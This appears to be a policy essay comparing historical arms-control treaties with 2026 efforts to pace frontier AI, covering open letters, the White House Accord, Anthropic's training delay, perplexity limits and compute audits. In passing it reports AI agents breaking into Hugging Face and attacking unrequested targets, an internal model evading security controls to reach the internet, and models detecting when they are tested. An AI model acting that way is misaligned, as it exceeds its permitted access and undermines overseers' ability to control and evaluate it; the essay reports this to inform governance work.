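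Talks have hardly begun. In August, after six months without the treaty, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two governments had no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026)). In late September the Kremlin said negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026)).

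On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that it set no timetable.

Rivalry may also be moving into weapons that New START did not cover. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to put more emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons. American officials justify this partly by pointing to their adversaries' tactical weapons. The treaty also did not prevent its members from improving the weapons it covered. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks arsenals, found that all nine nuclear-armed states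 were still modernising theirs in 2025.

### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

Russia's offer to keep to the old limits resembles an idea that the American psychologist Charles Osgood published in 1962. To start cooperation between rivals who did not trust each other enough to negotiate, he proposed that one side announce a small concession, carry it out whether or not the other agreed to anything, and invite a similar step in return. The concession had to be easy to see and too small to leave the country exposed. If the other side matched it, the next step could be larger, and if the other side took advantage, the first could respond in kind. Osgood called this graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

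Such a step could help in a stag hunt by raising each side's confidence in the other. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival wants restraint. A rival that wants restraint would match the step 90% of the time, while one that plans to race would match it 20% of the time. If the rival matches it, the government's estimate rises to 82%. But if the step requires so little sacrifice that a rival planning to race would match it 80% of the time, the estimate rises only to 53%. The first step must therefore be small enough to risk, but large enough that a rival planning to race would be unlikely to match it.

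Osgood's best-known example came on 10 June 1963, when Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Later that month the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct "Hot Line" between their leaders. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the episode "the Kennedy experiment" and thought many of its gestures mattered more psychologically than strategically. By autumn the exchange had stalled, partly because West Germany objected and an American election was approaching.

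The order of events fits Osgood's theory, but most of the causes of the treaty predated the speech. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, traces the idea of a test ban to the mid-1950s and lists world opinion, allies and fear of proliferation among the pressures behind it. Kennedy had decided to seek a ban by April 1961, according to a history from the Hoover Institution. In the speech, he also announced that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had already agreed to talks in Moscow. Neither country had tested in the atmosphere since the previous December, so the halt did not interrupt any ongoing tests.

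An earlier offer, made in 1961 by Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, to ban atmospheric tests without international inspectors, had also failed. The official American record, *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, describes a later meeting at which Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked whether anyone objected to not repeating the offer and to refusing the same offer from Moscow, and nobody did. For a time, Washington preferred testing to a mutual halt, as a player in deadlock would. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both governments, and by 1963 both had finished large series of tests. Those changes probably did more to bring about a treaty than Kennedy's announcement, though the announcement may have made the final bargaining easier.

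Restraint without a treaty had also failed before. The superpowers stopped testing in 1958, and the United States dismantled most of its testing facilities. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 with a well-prepared programme, the American return was "technically agonizing" and very expensive, according to Ogle's history of the period. Kennedy's halt in 1963 was less risky because American laboratories could keep testing underground.

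### Whether the treaties changed anything

Some scholars think that arms treaties mostly record what states have already decided. Woolf writes that after relations between Washington and Moscow improved, the two countries concluded that they needed fewer weapons and "codified these lower numbers" in treaties. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that states can agree on arms control only when they are friendly enough not to need it. High compliance doesn't answer this objection. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out in 1996 that states may keep their treaties because the treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway.

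The history of the Washington treaty partly supports the sceptics. Congress might never have paid for Wilson's fleet, and Japan could hardly afford its own. But if the race was a stag hunt, the treaty could still have ended it by assuring each navy that the others would stop. The timing of Britain's new battleships in 1937 also suggests that the limit had been restraining construction.

The sceptics have a stronger case on the test ban. Washington and Moscow disagreed over how many inspections they would need to police a ban on underground tests, so they left those tests out. The treaty answered a worldwide fear of fallout and gave people some protection from it, but Woolf judges that it did little to slow the growth of arsenals. An essay in The New York Review of Books called it a bonanza for the military, because scientists learned to do nearly everything underground and perfected the multiple-warhead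 missile there.

### Conditions to look for in other races

Five conditions seem to have mattered in these cases, and an observer can look for them in any other race.

| Agreement | Can rivals count it? | Parties | Is cheating bearable? | Support at home | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Yes, in shipyards | 5 | Yes, with years of warning | Strong in the US, fragile in Japan | Number of cruisers |
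| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes, from fallout | 3 | Yes | Strong in the US | Underground tests |
| Launchers, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | 2 | Yes, with large arsenals | Strong in the US | Warheads per missile |
| Strategic warheads, 2010 | Yes, with inspectors | 2 | Yes, with large arsenals | Divided in the US | Tactical weapons |

Negotiators tend to limit what they can count, so it is fairly predictable that rivals will shift to weapons that are harder to count. If satellites can detect silos but not warheads, countries that agree to limit missiles will probably compete by adding warheads. The naval powers capped the number of heavy cruisers eight years after they first limited battleships, and Washington and Moscow capped strategic warheads nineteen years after they first limited missile launchers.

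A country can tolerate cheating more easily when treaty limits are high. Fifty hidden warheads would add about 3% to an arsenal of 1,550, but 50% to an arsenal of 100. Trump told Fox News in November that a country needs "only about ten". Ten hidden warheads would double an arsenal of that size, so very deep cuts would require much better verification. Governments can overlook small breaches when less is at stake. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes how both superpowers kept quiet about "technical violations" of the test ban. In 1970, for example, an American underground test called Baneberry released a cloud of radioactive dust 8,000 feet high.

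A third party can make a deal impossible even when everyone is honest. American opponents of New START wanted enough weapons to deter Russia and China together, while Russia has traditionally insisted on equality with the United States. If the United States must match the other two combined and Russia must match the United States, both demands can be met only if China has no warheads. China has more than 600, and Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, expect it to have 1,500 by 2035. China also has less reason to accept a cap while the other two have more than 5,000 each (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

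One side could ease this problem by changing what it requires of its own nuclear forces. The Pentagon's planned guidance may put less emphasis on being able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, a requirement that the Arms Control Association calls a key driver of arms racing. If the United States needed only enough surviving weapons to retaliate, it would not have to match Russia and China combined.

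Public support for arms control can fade after a treaty as well as before one. *From Activism to Apathy*, a history of American attitudes to nuclear weapons, describes how the Senate approved the test ban overwhelmingly in 1963 and the public then lost interest in the issue for years. Fallout had alarmed people because it reached their food and their children, while extra warheads inside existing silos were much easier to ignore.

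## The 2026 attempts to slow frontier AI together

In the second half of 2026, employees and executives of frontier AI companies began asking for ways to slow down together, even though the companies were competing for customers and staff and governments were competing for power. They call the idea pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models advance without stopping development. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thought pacing would probably happen in some form, but complained that "no one knows what that means." Nobody has agreed what to count in frontier AI, whereas arms negotiators could count battleships in a shipyard or silos in a satellite photograph.

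### From the employees' letter to the Paris Call

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an ambitious plan that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in early July. The plan aims to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries.

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 people have signed. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines signed because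 the letter would help create "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Common knowledge matters if the race is a stag hunt. But signing required little of anyone, so someone who planned to race could have signed too.

OpenAI stopped some work after accidents. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, another internal model got around security controls and onto the internet, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

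That month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been speeding up AI research since the summer, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but he now believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

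He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Their support did not commit their companies to any particular limit.

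On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the Accord creates no legally binding rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the promises legal force.

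Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

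### The proposals of 30 November

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable.

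Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and developers could raise those limits once they showed adequate safeguards. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) dismissed this as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits."

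None of these steps legally requires a company to slow down. Companies have acted on some of them, and the rest are requests or promises.

| Step | What a company has done | What is still a request or promise |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | – | US support for pacing tools |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | Stopped some of its own training for a time | – |
| Amodei's essay, September | Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators | Limits shared by companies and countries |
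| White House Accord, September | – | Audits, internal controls, board oversight |
| Paris Call, November | – | Outside testing, alerts about incidents |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Delayed pretraining | A 14-day wait, new federal law |
| OpenAI, November | Published measurements of its models | Common limits on capability |

### Embedded evaluators and waiting periods

A company that secretly breaks a pacing agreement gains an advantage until its rivals find out, which might not happen before it releases its model. Embedded evaluators could detect a violation sooner. Under Amodei's plan, people from an outside group such as METR would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, check that it keeps its promises, and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.

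With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9 a month, a company does better by showing restraint if its rivals would discover cheating within six months. If automated research raises the temptation payoff from 5 to 9, they have to discover it within two months. An evaluator who reads the company's records every week could discover cheating in time in both cases, but a rival who waits for the next product launch might be too late.

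If only Anthropic has evaluators, they can reassure OpenAI about Anthropic, but Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI. Evaluators also need to be independent of the company they watch. According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposed rules in June under which a rating and assignment system would match evaluators to companies, to stop companies from picking the most lenient one.

Waiting periods reduce what a company gains by being ahead. Amodei wants a law that would keep each significantly more capable model out of AI research for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Suppose each generation of models needs only half a month to produce the next, and one company is three months ahead.

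| Wait before using a new model for research | Time per generation | Generations ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 months | 6 |
| 14 days | 1 month | 3 |
| 60 days | 2.5 months | 1.2 |
| 90 days | 3.5 months | 0.9 |

If each generation took a year to develop, a 60-day wait would hardly matter. The rule therefore has the most effect when progress is fastest, which is when a small lead is most tempting.

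In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if it stayed in force throughout. These estimates come from a model with very wide uncertainty, and for the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that the rule would cover every small improvement. If it covered only models at least 10% better than the last, a company could make ten improvements of 9% each and more than double its models' capability without ever waiting.

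### Laws and lawsuits

Legislation can bind companies that would never volunteer. If the law fines a company 3 whenever it defects, T falls from 5 to 2 and P from 1 to −2. Each company then does better by holding back, whatever its rivals do, so it doesn't have to trust them.

Amodei wants a federal law to require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and waiting periods, and to let the government block models whose risks are unacceptable. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects bitter disputes over its use, since nobody can yet measure the risks well. The AI Futures Project prefers limits on the computing power companies use for research, and thinks the US government could impose pacing "with essentially no further preparation".

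A court could also bind several competitors at once. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity.

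If the nonprofits won, none of the five companies would have to fear that the other four were still racing. But an order against the companies would not stop a Chinese developer. It would also halt development rather than slow it, and Amodei opposes a halt. The case may also make executives less candid, because any public warning they give about AI can now become evidence against their companies.

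### What Anthropic's delay signals

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is so much shorter than six weeks mainly because Anthropic has delayed only one stage of one model while its other research continues. Researchers can keep testing ideas and improving existing models, then apply what they learn to the delayed run.

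So the delay matters more for what it shows about Anthropic's intentions than for how much it slows AI development, and how much it shows depends on whether a company that meant to race would have done the same. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would now use its computers for later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

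Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic sincerely wants restraint. If a company planning to race would be half as likely as a sincere one to announce such a delay, the announcement raises that estimate to 67%. If evaluators also confirmed that the spare computers were doing safety work, and a racing company would be a tenth as likely as a sincere one to accept that inspection, the estimate would rise to 95%, a larger increase than a few extra weeks of delay would produce.

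### Perplexity as a speed limit

A common limit needs a measure that companies can't satisfy while becoming more dangerous. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity captures how well a model predicts text after pretraining.

A language model reads text in fragments called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, its loss is

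L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and its perplexity is e raised to the power L. Better predictions mean a lower loss. OpenAI measures this on its own private code, which it keeps out of training so that no model can have memorised the answers.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and says that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. That drop in loss means the typical probability for the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour much better.

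They might not have long to agree. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the first rate and less than five months at the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a suspicion that the acceleration is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this.

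The scores are not comparable between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens, which makes each one easier to predict. Suppose one model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.76, and another splits it into 400 with an average loss of 0.50. The second looks better, but its total loss is 200 and the first model's is 190, so it predicts the passage slightly worse. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would fix this, and OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments were easy. Each company would still be testing on its own code, so they would also need a shared text that an outsider kept secret from all of them.

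A deeper problem is that perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and published his own company's losses in return. According to The Rupture Brief, his figures show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. A limit on loss that allowed GPT-4o would have allowed o1 too. Mowshowitz similarly notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable.

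Kaplan expects companies facing a limit on pretraining to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path." Similarly, the naval powers responded to limits on battleships by building cruisers. Kaplan also thinks companies could game the measure. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman suggests that a company could train a model to predict text slightly worse without losing any ability it cared about. Davidmanheim answers that most other measures would be easier to cheat.

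Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so his plan could overcome these objections if developers agree on the other measurements. Tests of what finished models can do would catch gains from reinforcement learning, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Pachocki admits that the measurements also give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

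### Checking computing power and training runs

Inspectors can check how much computing power a company has more easily than how the company uses it. Frontier models need huge numbers of chips, which come from few suppliers, fill large buildings and draw a lot of electricity. Inspectors can compare purchase records, power bills and the machines.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log every job their chips run, including who ran it, how long it took, and which model and data it used. The company would sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research, and leaves 7% idle. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting work on making models more capable to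 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration as AI improves itself, by a year. They doubt a year would be enough and would use it to prepare longer-lasting rules.

Logs are only useful if they are complete. A company with a million chips that reports 7% as idle could secretly train a model on those 70,000. Power readings might expose that, but an auditor at the company's own data centres would miss chips it had rented under another name. Chipmakers' and cloud providers' records would help if they covered every large buyer.

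The purpose of a job is much harder to verify. Research on why models cheat may also show how to train better ones, and a company under a cap has a strong incentive to call it safety work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept that no definition will sort every case correctly. They would rather count some harmless work against the cap than leave dangerous work uncounted. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would restrict safety research as much as other work.

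Better research methods can also offset a limit on chips. If capabilities work were cut from 64% of computing power to 15%, methods that made research 4.3 times as efficient would restore the old pace. Auditors can't stop researchers from finding them. Stein-Perlman raises a related problem with limits on finished models, under which companies would keep accumulating better methods. Anyone who stole those methods could use them at once.

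Even an honest company with perfect records can't yet show that its model is safe. Evaluators can confirm that the company ran every promised test and devoted the promised share of its computing power to safety. But Pachocki expects the main ways of auditing a model's alignment to get worse as models improve. For now, evaluators can verify that companies are moving slowly more reliably than they can verify that companies are being careful.

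### Competition law

Competition law bars rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because such agreements usually hurt customers. An agreement to delay better models could look much the same. If three companies each spend $10 billion a year on training and agree to halve it, together they save $15 billion a year, and none of them has to worry about being overtaken by the others.

Amodei writes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support." OpenAI has pledged to build voluntary standards with other companies "with or without government support." The legal risk probably depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a way to detect escaped models is easier to defend than agreeing not to release new models before a set date.

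A statute would largely solve the problem, since companies that obey the same law haven't conspired with each other. Without one, each company could announce its own limit and keep to it only while the others did. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as limits that companies could adopt individually. Conditional limits like these would resemble the tacit collusion of the pricing programs, except that the public might benefit. They would also be fragile, because a company could drop its limit at any time without breaking an agreement.

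### Rules written by the leaders

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had already predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. A $50 million safety review costs a company with $10 billion in sales 0.5% of its revenue, but it costs a company with $100 million in sales half of its revenue. Lawmakers can limit this burden on smaller companies by applying the rules only to companies with enough computing power to train a frontier model.

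A proposal is better judged by its details than by its author's motives. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and would leave companies liable for harm even if they complied with it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Neither provision protects Anthropic. OpenAI's proposals from June look more self-interested. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found that they spelled out the preemption of state laws far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rules would depend on.

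The form of a limit also determines who benefits. If the leader's capability is 100, its rival's is 80, and nobody may exceed 110, the rival can catch up. A rule that halves everyone's rate of progress keeps the leader in front for longer. Under OpenAI's proposed ceiling, the leading company could therefore lose its lead, unless each company may pass the ceiling once it meets the safety conditions on its own. In that case, the leader would have a good chance of meeting them first.

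### Developers outside the agreement

American rules would not bind Chinese developers, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A two-month delay is shorter than that lead, but the year that Larsen and Dean hope to gain could erase it. Slowing the leading developers might also slow the followers, since some of them train on the outputs of the leaders' models, but nobody knows by how much.

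Lifland and Amodei disagree about what this implies because they disagree about how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking Chinese cooperation. Lifland thinks safety requires slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead allows, and therefore an international deal. He would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and if negotiations failed, he would resume it as slowly as the race allowed.

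China has reason to distrust Amodei's version. He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, so Chinese officials could see pacing as a way for American companies to make their lead safer while export controls hold China back. Lifland's pause would be more convincing because it would require a larger sacrifice, but if China kept racing, the United States would have given up part of its lead for nothing. Embedded evaluators would reassure Beijing only if it trusted them, and it has little reason to trust an American organisation working inside an American company.

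### The cost of waiting

A slowdown also delays any benefits of AI. Amodei takes this seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If AI would eventually save a million lives a year, a two-month delay would mean about 167,000 more deaths. But if AI might also kill all 8 billion people, a delay that lowers that risk by more than about 0.002 percentage points would, on average, save more lives than it loses.

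That is a very low threshold, but a delay doesn't automatically meet it. If companies spend the two months improving their models in ways the rules don't cover, people wait longer for treatments and the risk may be no lower. The case for pacing therefore depends on what researchers do with the time, and so far only the companies decide that.
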